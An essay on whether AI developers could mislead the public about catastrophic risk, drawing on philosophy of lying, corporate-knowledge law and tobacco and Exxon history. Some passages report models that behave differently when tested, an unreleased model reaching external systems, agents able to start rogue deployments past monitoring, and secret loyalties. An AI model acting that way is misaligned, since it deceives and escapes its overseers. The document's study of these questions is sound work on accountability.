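# Whether AI developers could mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and how it could be recognised

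## What AI developers know about catastrophic risk that the public does not

The companies that build advanced AI systems are also the main source of information about how dangerous those systems are. They train the models (programs learned from data), run most of the safety tests and decide which results to publish. They also gain or lose depending on what governments, customers and investors believe about the danger. Could a developer mislead the public about catastrophic risk, by playing it down or exaggerating it, and how could people outside the company tell?

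Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that an AI system causes or enables harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or a seizure of power. There is no agreed threshold for "very large". Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, polled 272 experts in late 2025 and counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. An earlier forecasting tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths. Definitions can differ even within one company. OpenAI publishes two frameworks for managing severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the other may define catastrophic risk differently. Two statements that the risk is "low" may therefore refer to different outcomes.

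This section is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. In 2026 they include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The group is small partly because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide.

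### Three kinds of catastrophe

One catastrophic risk is misuse, in which a person or a state uses an AI system to, for example, design a pathogen or attack a power grid. In a research agenda from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that several developers' tests no longer rule out a "high" level of biological misuse risk, a finding based on the developers' own reports. They add that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

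Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer does not promptly stop it. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition, under which a system escapes everyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In that report, Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time could not do this. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, set a lower bar in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It looked at "rogue deployments", in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring. Both judgements can be right, because staff might still find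 and stop a small rogue deployment. They also rest on different evidence, since METR used the companies' unreleased models, while the *International AI Safety Report* drew on work published before December 2025.

The remaining risk is that a small group, such as a company's leadership or a faction within a government, seizes power. Today anyone who wants to rule needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that this check weakens as AI replaces human labour and judgement. The developer may itself be the source of this risk, for instance if it gave a model a secret loyalty, meaning an undisclosed disposition to serve one actor's interests.

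### What only the developer sees

The main thing the public cannot see is the newest models. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, as Bengio and colleagues note, so people outside those companies base their opinions on weaker systems. OpenAI observed in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world still thinks of AI as "chatbots and better search", though the company already had systems that went well beyond this.

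Developers also know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up along the way, and how the model did on internal tests. They usually publish only a summary. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey. METR (2026) also read the unredacted text of another Anthropic report from that year, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, while the public received a redacted version.

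A developer can search the logs of what its models did in testing and in use, including any incidents. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported one from that year, in which an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during an internal test. An outsider has to ask the company how often such incidents happen or how close a near miss came.

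Staff opinions are harder to establish. Engineers and safety researchers have used the unreleased models and talk to one another about them. The public hears their views when they resign, when someone leaks them, or when the company chooses to quote them, as OpenAI did in 2026 with its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's call for "extreme caution". But these opinions aren't necessarily knowledge, and METR (2026) thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

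This gap can persist even in court. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists seven things that one side in such disputes tends to have and the other to lack: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. It also describes how claimants must show why evidence matters to get access to it, but often can't show this without access. Much of the paper's material concerns older software. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings where the parties fought over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples for criminal trials. Even an accurate description of a system can omit an important detail. When a court ordered disclosure of a similar program, FST, an audit of its code found a design choice, absent from the published method, that overstated the likelihood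 of guilt.

Companies withhold information to protect intellectual property, stay ahead of competitors and keep their models secure, so secrecy is not suspicious in itself. Bengio and colleagues accept these reasons as legitimate but point out that the same secrecy can hide bad practice.

No one, including the developer, can yet reliably predict what a new model will do or guarantee that it will avoid a particular harm. Some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues describe how Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much of this in one Claude model that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of how well the model's aims matched its developer's. A company in that position has far more evidence than the public but may still have no firm idea of the probability of a catastrophe. Its vague answers may therefore be honest,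 which complicates any accusation of deceit.

### Where developers speak, and who is listening

Frontier developers share information through several channels, which reach different readers. When they release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes how they trained and tested the model. Some also publish risk reports, which assess the dangers their models pose and the safeguards against them. Researchers, outside evaluators and specialist journalists read these long technical documents, and most other people learn about them second-hand. Regulators are the most likely readers of compliance documents, such as the framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union.

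Testimony goes to legislators, who can ask follow-up questions and call other witnesses. For example, METR's *Updates* (2026) lists written testimony on AI agent incidents that METR's president, Chris Painter, gave to the US Senate in September 2026. Interviews and podcasts reach a much wider audience, and executives speak more loosely there. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling one podcast that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. His estimate covered both model failures and misuse by people and states. Advertising is aimed at customers and mostly describes what the product can do for them.

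Companies write securities filings for investors, and for the lawyers and regulators who may later hold them to what they wrote. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put the section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

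Little can be inferred from the length of Anthropic's filing, because US rules require a company selling shares to disclose what could hurt the investment. A company can be sued for leaving out a danger that later materialises, while listing a remote one does it little harm, so its lawyers have good reason to include remote dangers. The filing shows that Anthropic regards catastrophe as possible enough to mention, but it gives no probability. The filing is still useful here because it puts the company on record with investors, whose interests differ from those of podcast listeners or customers, and anyone can compare what the company tells each audience.

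### How far experts disagree

There is no agreed estimate of catastrophic risk, so a company's honesty can't be tested by comparing its estimate with the right answer. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues polled put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for the centralisation of power, assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the figures fell to 12%, 12% and 11%. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates for 2030 of between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of the difference probably comes from how catastrophe is defined, since $100 billion of damage is a far lower threshold than 800 million deaths.

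Estimates still differ widely when people answer almost the same question. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which indicates that a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports these results alongside a mean of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard University, who answered a slightly altered version of the question before an event on AI risk. People who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried about AI risk than most.

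Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from effectively zero, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Field also found that the experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety research were the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. Sources can also differ on a single person's estimate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives 50% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 10% to 20% and notes that many such figures come without a time frame or a common definition of the disaster.

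Some well-informed people would agree with a developer who put the risk at 1%, and others would agree with one who said 20%, so neither number is a sign of dishonesty by itself. Showing deception requires other evidence, such as a difference between what a company says publicly and what it believes privately.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Evidence of that sort is rarely conclusive on its own, and people who already distrust a company tend to treat almost anything as proof. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives a disciplined way to decide how much a new fact should change an opinion. It starts from a prior, the probability one gives a hypothesis before seeing the fact. It also requires the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the fact is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

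Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is deceiving the public about a danger. Then a document comes to light of a kind that is four times as likely to turn up at a deceptive company as at an honest one. Imagine 100 such companies, 20 deceptive and 80 honest. If this kind of document turns up at 80% of the deceptive companies and 20% of the honest ones, 16 of each will have one. Half of the companies with the document are deceptive, so the probability rises from 20% to 50%.

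The same sum is quicker in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

which gives 1/4 × 4 = 1, or even odds. The calculation uses only the ratio. The document could be rare among deceivers, turning up at 8% of them and 2% of honest companies, and the answer would still be 50%.

A fact with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the prior, however damning it may feel. Secrecy about training data has a ratio close to 1, because honest companies also have commercial reasons for it. A second fact with a ratio of 4 would move even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, but only if it were independent of the first. Two newspaper stories about the same leaked memo are not independent, so they count as one piece of evidence.

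## Lying, misleading and honest uncertainty when the speaker is a company

Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule requires a definite hypothesis, and "the company is deceiving the public" could mean several things. The company may have said something it believed to be false, chosen true sentences that leave a false impression, or made a claim without caring whether it was true. Each of these has to be proved separately and distinguished from a sincere mistake, which isn't deception.

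### Lying and its neighbours

These notions differ in what the speaker believes, what the speaker intends and what effect the words have.

| Notion | Speaker's belief | Speaker's intention | Effect on the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | The statement is false | To deceive, on the traditional definition | None required |
| Misleading with true words | Each sentence is true | May or may not be to mislead | A false belief |
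| Misleading omission | What remains is true | May or may not be to mislead | A false belief that the missing fact would have prevented |
| Disinformation | Any | To mislead | A false belief is likely |
| Bullshit | No concern for whether the statement is true | To serve some other purpose | None required |
| Exaggeration | The matter is smaller or less certain than stated | Usually to persuade | None required |
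| Motivated reasoning | The statement is true, a belief shaped by self-interest | To be accurate | None required |
| Honest uncertainty | As doubtful as the statement suggests | To convey that doubt | None required |

A lie can be true, and it is still a lie if nobody believes it. *What Is Disinformation?* (Fallis, 2015) gives the example of someone who tells the police that a friend is hiding in the cemetery while believing the friend is somewhere else. If the friend happens to be in the cemetery, the speaker has lied without misleading anyone.

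Philosophers dispute the other conditions. Marsili (2023) argues in *Group Assertions and Group Lies* that a liar need not intend to deceive. In one example, everyone has seen proof that Volkswagen's board ordered a device for cheating emissions tests, but the company denies it because the denial protects the directors from conviction. The company doesn't expect to fool anyone, yet the denial still seems to be a lie.

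Marsili also thinks that a speaker can lie without being sure that the statement is false, as long as they think it is more likely to be false than true. This matters for catastrophic risk, where hardly anyone is certain. On this view, an executive who says "the risk is very low" while thinking that it probably isn't would be lying.

Philosophers such as Jennifer Saul distinguish lying from misleading people with true words. Marsili imagines an e-cigarette maker whose internal review finds that the battery can explode. The board hides the finding and lets its marketers claim only that the smoke is safe. The advertisements are true, but customers conclude that the product is safe. Philosophers disagree about whether misleading people in this way is morally any better than lying.

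An omission misleads only if the audience has some reason to expect the missing fact. A company that publishes no test results hides all of them but does not necessarily mislead anyone. If it publishes a long list of results, however, it invites readers to assume that the important ones are included.

Disinformation usually means misleading information that someone spreads in order to mislead. It can be true, as in Fallis's example of a television commercial in which one roach killer beat a rival brand, using roaches bred to resist the rival's poison. Fallis's own definition is broader and covers any misleading information that has the function of misleading, either because someone designed it to mislead or because its source regularly benefits when people believe it. This includes conspiracy theories that attract readers to a website, even if the website's owner sincerely believes them.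 *The Price of Disinformation* (Henricksen, 2025) uses a definition closer to legal thinking, under which the information must be false and the speaker must know this or recklessly disregard it. That definition excludes the roach commercial because what it showed was true.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech by people who don't care whether what they say is true. In an example Marsili adapts from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, an oil company's managers announce, without having checked, that the chemicals they are spraying on a spill are safe. They aren't lying in Marsili's sense, because they are no more confident that the claim is false than that it is true.

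Exaggeration can be a lie or merely misleading, depending on how much the speaker exaggerates. Someone who thinks it will probably rain and says "it will rain" overstates their confidence, but Marsili thinks it would be odd to call this a lie. Similarly, an executive who thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely than not and says one "will" happen misleads people about how sure they are, but an executive who says the same while privately putting the chance at 5% is lying.

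Motivated reasoning is hard to tell from lying because the words may be identical and only the speaker's private belief differs. A company is honest about its uncertainty if it expresses neither more nor less doubt in public than it has in private, even if it turns out to be badly wrong.

### Whether a company can believe anything

All of these definitions refer to a speaker's beliefs or intentions, and it isn't obvious that a company has any. Lackey applies the ordinary definition of lying to groups. *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* (Hormio, 2022) quotes her definition, on which a group lies when it states something it believes to be false and intends to be deceptive about it in making the statement. The difficulty is saying when a group believes something.

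The simplest view, which philosophers call summative, is that a group believes whatever all or nearly all of its members believe. This fits a small club better than a company, where most of the accountants and lawyers have no opinion about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Groups can also follow rules of evidence that don't bind their members. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Do Groups Know* describes a jury that has to ignore hearsay. Every juror privately believes the defendant is guilty because of the hearsay, but the rest of the evidence supports the defendant's innocence.

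Examples like this have led many philosophers to the joint acceptance view, under which a group believes whatever its members openly agree to treat as the group's position. Lackey's objection, in *Group belief* (Oxford University Press), uses a lightly fictionalised version of the tobacco company Philip Morris. Its directors all believe that smoking causes cancer, but they agree that the company's official position is that smoking doesn't harm people's health. On the joint acceptance view, the company believes its official position and so isn't lying when it advertises that position. Any company could then avoid lying by having its directors agree to adopt a false claim as its position. Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, argues that this objection is not decisive, but defenders of the view still need a way to distinguish what a company believes from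 what it merely says in public.

Another approach is to have the members vote on the reasons for a conclusion and treat whatever follows from the results as the group's belief. Suppose three reviewers agree that a model is dangerous if and only if it could help build a pathogen, users could get round its safeguards, and nobody would notice in time. Each reviewer rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. Every claim then passes by two votes to one, so the group believes that the model is dangerous although no reviewer does. Lackey objects that a group could change its voting rule to get the belief it wants. *The Epistemology of Groups*, a review of Lackey's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that a group's charter could fix the rule in advance.

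Lackey's own account sets two conditions for a group to believe a claim: a significant percentage of its "operative members", meaning those with authority over the question, must believe it, and their combined reasons must not be "substantively incoherent". The review points out that members often agree for different reasons, which makes it unclear how new evidence should change the group's belief. For example, half of a safety team might trust a model because it is too weak to do much harm, while the other half trusts it because its safeguards are strong. If someone then breaks the safeguards, only the second half has reason to change its mind. The reviewer suspects that few group beliefs would remain if such differences ruled them out.

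Hormio argues that, to be honest, a statement by an expert organisation must not conflict with what the organisation's own experts know, unless the organisation can give a coherent reason for the change. The organisation must also have formed its position in good faith, using the best evidence it could feasibly get. Hormio imagines an oil company whose scientists report to the board that climate science is reliable. The directors sincerely reject this for ideological reasons and pay for an advertisement that calls the science poorly understood. Hormio counts the advertisement as a lie by the company because the scientists are its operative members on scientific questions.

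On this account, a company can lie even when everyone who approved the statement believed it. This stops a company from escaping blame by putting true believers in charge, but it also extends the word "lie" to motivated reasoning. An outsider who calls such a company a liar is likely to give the false impression that its directors knew better.

### What courts count as corporate knowledge

US courts face a similar problem, because many white-collar crimes require the defendant to have acted knowingly. Under the usual rule, *respondeat superior*, a company is liable for what its employees do in the course of their jobs. But prosecutors must find one employee who had all the required knowledge, so a company can escape conviction if that knowledge is spread across several people.

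The collective knowledge doctrine closes this gap by adding together what different employees know. Its best-known case is *United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 appeal about a bank's failure to report cash transactions over $10,000. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew them all.

*Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) shows that the doctrine is less clear than it sounds. Suppose one teller knows that a customer withdrew $5,500, a teller at another branch knows of a second $5,500 withdrawal, and a third employee knows the $10,000 rule. Both withdrawals were by the same customer. If the bank knows only what its employees know, it knows these three facts but not that it has to file a report, because nobody has put them together. Courts can hold the bank liable only by crediting it with a conclusion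 that nobody drew. Without a limit on this, a company would count as knowing everything that follows from what its employees know.

Critics say the doctrine punishes a company for negligence, such as poor internal communication, as if it had acted knowingly. Diamantis proposes two tests for when a company should count as knowing something. One is how much it would have cost the company to bring the information together, and the other is how well similar companies would have done with the same information.

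Courts have been much less willing to combine employees' intentions. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) reports that they have generally refused to combine pieces of innocent knowledge into a guilty state of mind, though they are more suspicious when a company has deliberately kept its employees from sharing information. The article, written by lawyers who welcome limits on corporate liability, also reports that senior Justice Department officials spoke in 2025 of moving away from collective knowledge theories.

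Even the leading case may not show that a company can know something no single employee knew. Diamantis writes that no employee of the Bank of New England knew both the legal limit and that the transactions exceeded it. But Nyquist and colleagues point out that the appeal court discussed a head teller who knew that transactions were reportable and once deliberately failed to report one because the customer was "a good customer". If the court based its decision on this, the bank would have lost anyway under the ordinary rule, which treats an employee's knowledge as the company's.

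### Four invented cases

Suppose a developer's safety team estimates a 10% chance that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe. The press office doesn't know this and tells reporters that the risk is "very low". No individual lies, because the press officers believe what they say and the safety team makes no public statement. But reporters now have a false belief about what the company's experts think, whatever the true risk is.

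On Lackey's definition, the company hasn't lied unless someone intended to deceive, for example by deliberately withholding the safety team's estimate from the press office. Marsili doesn't require that intention, so the company has lied if the team's view counts as the company's, but Marsili leaves open whether it does. For Hormio, whether the company knew about the estimate depends on whether it went through the proper channels. The company knew if the team reported it to the board, but this is less clear if it stayed in the team's own files. Hormio would also treat a false statement made once or twice as a possible honest mistake, but a repeated one as a lie.

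Nyquist and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure, in which one employee certifies to the government that the company has no conflict of interest. Another employee knows of a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. The company may escape liability under the ordinary rule, since neither employee knowingly made a false statement. Investors who sue over misleading statements face a similar obstacle. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), a federal appeals court held that they couldn't prove a company's intent to deceive by pointing to what employees unconnected with the statements knew. Diamantis's tests might lead to the opposite result, because emailing the safety team would have taken almost no effort.

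Nobody meant the statement to mislead, so it isn't disinformation in the usual sense, but it could become so. Fallis thinks that a source can turn an innocent error into disinformation if it sees people being misled and could correct them but doesn't. A company might also correct alarming mistakes quickly and let reassuring ones stand. Errors in its favour would then accumulate without anyone planning it, which is close to what Fallis means by information that misleads because its source benefits.

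Suppose the chief executive knows the team has a risk estimate, avoids asking for it, and tells an interviewer that the risk is very low. People who avoid a number often suspect what it is, so the statement may be a lie even though it looks like bullshit. It is a lie by Marsili's definition if the executive thinks the risk is probably substantial, and bullshit if the executive has no view and doesn't care. The executive may also sincerely believe that all is well and not want to hear otherwise, which is motivated reasoning. An interviewer couldn't tell these apart. The statement fails Hormio's good-faith condition in every case because better evidence was easy to get.

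Here the law is stricter than in the press office case. Courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they were aware it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Diamantis notes that this rule probably doesn't cover an executive who keeps other employees from learning something. The executive could also tell the interviewer, "I haven't seen any estimate that worries me." That would be true, but most listeners would assume the executive had looked.

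Another company's risk report lists twenty test results accurately and leaves out one in which the model evaded its monitors. Every sentence is true, so on most definitions nobody has lied. Marsili argues that Lackey's account of group assertion would wrongly make this kind of omission a lie, because it counts whatever a group intends to convey, including what it only implies. Lackey agrees that lying and misleading are different, so they disagree about how to draw the line. The omission is misleading if readers take the list to include every important result. If the writers meant to reassure people, the report is also disinformation on Fallis's definition, but not on Henricksen's, which requires the information to be false. A company can mislead in much the same way by passing on only the favourable findings from other people's research.

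The authors might instead have cut the result because it would help attackers. They could then foresee that the omission would mislead some readers without intending it to. Fallis once counted foreseeably misleading information as disinformation, but dropped this condition because satirists also foresee that some people will believe them. The authors could easily avoid misleading readers by writing that they left out a result for security reasons, and if security was their only motive, they had little reason not to say so.

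Suppose nine members of staff estimate the risk at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and the company publishes only the median, 2%. The mean is about 7.7%, and three of them put the risk at 10% or more. "Our staff's median estimate is 2%" is true, but it may suggest more agreement than there is.

"We believe the risk is 2%" is harder to judge, because only one person believes it. It isn't the company's belief on the summative view or on Lackey's, but it could be on the joint acceptance view if the staff agreed to let the median stand for the company. Six of the nine would accept that the risk is no more than 5%, which Lackey might count as a group belief if their reasons fit together. Marsili acknowledges that nobody has settled how to combine such divided opinions.

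Whether this is honest uncertainty depends on what counts as the company's doubt. If it is the spread of its staff's estimates, the company has expressed much less doubt in public than in private. But nine confident people who disagree are different from one person who is unsure, so one could argue that the company has no single degree of doubt to report. The motive is also unclear, since medians are a common way to summarise a survey. If the managers calculated both the mean and the median and chose the median because it was lower, they meant to mislead, but if they always publish medians, they may not have thought about the choice.

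### How a public can be misled without a liar

The press office and the survey could both leave the public with a false belief even if everyone involved was sincere. Large organisations divide up their work, so the people who know most about a risk are often not the ones who talk about it. Staff who find the company's optimism implausible may also leave, and their replacements may share that optimism. The company's statements will then lean towards optimism even if all the staff say what they think.

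People who study misleading science have often looked for bad motives. *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them* (de Melo-Martín, 2023) argues that motives are an unreliable test, because bad ones can produce good research. In the 1960s and 1970s, the sugar industry funded studies of fat's role in heart disease. The results were arguably sound, but they drew attention away from sugar. An outsider who checked only the studies' accuracy, or only the funders' sincerity, would have missed part of the problem.

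Even if nobody lied, someone may still be to blame for carelessness. In the press office case, most of the blame belongs to whoever let people make public statements about risk without consulting the safety team, and the press officers may deserve very little. Calling them liars would be unfair, and it would give the company an easy defence, since it could show that they were sincere.

Punishing individuals would not help much either. If the company replaced its press officers, the new ones still wouldn't hear about the 10% estimate. It would be better for the safety team to check every public statement about risk. The company in the survey case could publish all nine estimates. The chief executive who doesn't ask needs a different remedy, such as a rule that the safety team must send the executive its estimate in writing. An executive who then said "very low" could no longer claim not to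 know the estimate.

Penalties for deceit work best against people who decide to deceive, and the law has trouble punishing even some of them. Henricksen argues that US fraud law focuses on the deception of particular people, while the First Amendment often protects those who deceive the public at large. Penalties can also make companies less willing to investigate. Diamantis observes that the internal audits a company needs to prevent wrongdoing can also produce the knowledge that makes its conduct a crime. A law that punished only knowing falsehoods about catastrophic risk would therefore give a chief executive another reason to avoid learning about that risk.

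## What tobacco, oil and other industries knew and what they said

American tobacco companies paid scientists to study the dangers of smoking, kept many of the results to themselves and told the public something else. Courts and historians have since read the companies' papers and found a large private-public gap, meaning a difference between what a company concludes internally and what it tells the public on the same question at the same time. Oil, chemical and social media companies have left similar records, some less damning than others, and the makers of CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, are much harder to condemn.

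### Cigarettes and the "open question"

In December 1953, the heads of the largest US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for their industry's survival, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. They turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and agreed that no company would present its cigarettes as less harmful than a rival's. In a planning memo quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the firm ruled out any claim that a filter made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what". Without that agreement, a company might have advertised a safer cigarette, thereby admitting that the others were dangerous.

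On 4 January 1954, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee published *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, aimed at an estimated 43 million people. In it, the tobacco companies conceded that respectable doctors had done the experiments linking smoking to cancer in mice, but said that cancer researchers didn't regard the results as conclusive. They promised more research through their new committee. TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* notes that Hill & Knowlton ran the committee.

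The advertisement may not have been false when it appeared. *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006), the trial judgment in the government's case against the industry, found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists had not yet reached a consensus. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report marked that consensus, so "not proven" was a defensible description of the science in January 1954. But the judgment also found that the companies had recognised the link in internal documents during the 1950s, and they went on calling it an open question for more than forty years. The claim became less honest as the evidence accumulated, though its wording hardly changed.

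Philip Morris hired the scientist William Farone in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette. He testified that he had never talked with a scientist at the company who denied that smoking caused disease. The executives he spoke to discussed how the company should respond to the evidence, not whether it was valid.

The industry's most famous document is a 1969 memo from the files of Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker. In a passage reproduced in Trinity College's *Fake News*, its unnamed author wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The memo is better evidence of a strategy than of what its author believed, since someone who sincerely thought the science was weak might also want to publicise doubt. A letter from William Kloepfer, the head of public relations at the industry's Tobacco Institute, is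 more incriminating. He warned the institute's president that their basic position might lead to a finding that they were making "false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

By the early 1970s, tobacco companies also understood that people who switched to low-tar cigarettes inhaled more deeply or smoked more, and so took in about as much tar as before. The D.C. Circuit described evidence that for some time the companies understood this better than regulators or public health experts did, while they marketed low-tar brands to smokers worried about their health.

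When evidence emerged that second-hand smoke was harmful, tobacco companies feared that their own research would produce unfavourable results. They set up a centre to fund studies that would appear independent. Philosophers have since built formal models of how such funding can mislead people even when every study is sound.

Leaks and lawsuits made the tobacco companies' papers public. Thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson reached journalists and researchers in 1994, four decades after the Frank Statement, and state lawsuits then forced the companies to release millions more. The federal government sued in 1999. After a nine-month trial with almost 14,000 exhibits, the judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. The ruling contained more than 4,000 findings of fact, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. Philip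 Morris USA Inc* (2016). The government failed to prove some of its claims, including that the companies had deliberately held back designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

The companies objected that the judge had blamed them for a "collective intent" that no employee had. The D.C. Circuit shared their doubts about collective intent but thought there was enough evidence of individuals' intent. For example, in 1971 the president of Philip Morris denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies, two years after his head of research had told him otherwise. In most cases the evidence was indirect. A company's researchers repeatedly reached a conclusion, staff accepted it in internal memos, and a senior executive then publicly said the opposite. A court could infer from this that the executive meant to deceive, even if nobody could show that the executive had received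 a particular memo.

R.J. Reynolds (2010) replied in a petition to the Supreme Court that the statements were opinions about ongoing scientific disputes, and that nobody had found that any individual said something they believed to be false. The case did rely heavily on inference, but the alternative is that heads of research across the industry didn't know what their own departments had found for decades. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the D.C. Circuit's decision in place. The companies' court-ordered corrections ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, more than 60 years after the Frank Statement.

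### Who else spread the doubt

Some of the scientists who defended tobacco also disputed other dangers. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, focuses on a few eminent physicists who had made their careers in Cold War science, including Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer. Seitz had run a medical research programme for R.J. Reynolds. Between them, the physicists challenged the evidence on second-hand smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Oreskes and Conway think politics explains this better than money, because the physicists saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism.

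If that is right, the physicists may have believed much of what they said. Their arguments would then be motivated reasoning, but a company that repeated them while knowing they were wrong would be deceiving people. Not everyone accepts this account of their motives. The son of William Nierenberg, another of the physicists, has argued with two co-authors that a 1983 climate report reflected the views of the expert committee his father chaired, not his father's politics.

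Oreskes and Conway also argue that scientists never reach complete certainty and improve their theories by questioning them, so an interested party can always find open questions to exploit. In the 1960s nobody knew exactly how smoke made a lung cell cancerous, but this was no reason to doubt that smokers got lung cancer far more often than other people. Oreskes and Conway conclude that the public should look to the considered judgement of the relevant experts instead of waiting for proof. This is good advice about smoking, but it is less helpful about AI, where the experts disagree widely.

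### What Exxon's scientists projected

In 2015, journalists published internal documents showing that Exxon's scientists had been warning executives about global warming since at least 1977. ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, accused the journalists of picking out damaging passages and invited people to read the documents for themselves.

In a 2017 study, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared 187 ExxonMobil documents on climate change. These included internal papers, scientific articles and "advertorials", opinion pieces that Mobil and later ExxonMobil paid to place in *The New York Times*. About 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the scientific papers acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12% of the advertorials did so, and 81% expressed doubt.

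While that study examined words, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined the company's temperature projections in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched the graphs and tables in 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications, and found 16 projections in 12 documents dated between 1977 and 2003. The company's scientists had produced 12 of the projections with their own models, usually together with academics, and had taken the other four from outside research.

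Supran and colleagues compared the rate of warming in each projection with the rate that followed. A projection passed if the uncertainty in both rates could explain the difference between them. Ten of the 16 projections passed, or 63%. Some graphs contained several projections, and counting each graph or table only once gave ten out of 12, or 83%. The study's summary gives these two figures as a range. When the researchers corrected for differences between the expected and actual build-up of greenhouse gases, the figure was 75% by either count.

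This test favours vague forecasts, because a projection with wide error bars passes more easily. The researchers therefore also calculated a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming temperatures won't change. The average was 67% for all 16 projections and between 72% and 75% for those from the company's own models. Independent scientists' projections from the same period averaged 69%, so the company's scientists did about as well overall, although their earliest projection was poor because it predicted too much warming.

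In public, Exxon's executives were much less sure. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, wrote in 2000 that scientists didn't know enough about climate change to make reasonable predictions. In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. The company's 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C.

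Forecasters can be right by luck without being confident, so Supran and colleagues also looked at how much uncertainty the scientists had reported at the time. The scientists reported about ±21%, compared with ±16% for independent academics, and their range excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming. The executives expressed far more doubt in public. A 1988 internal memo, which set out a public position of emphasising the uncertainty in the science, helps to explain why.

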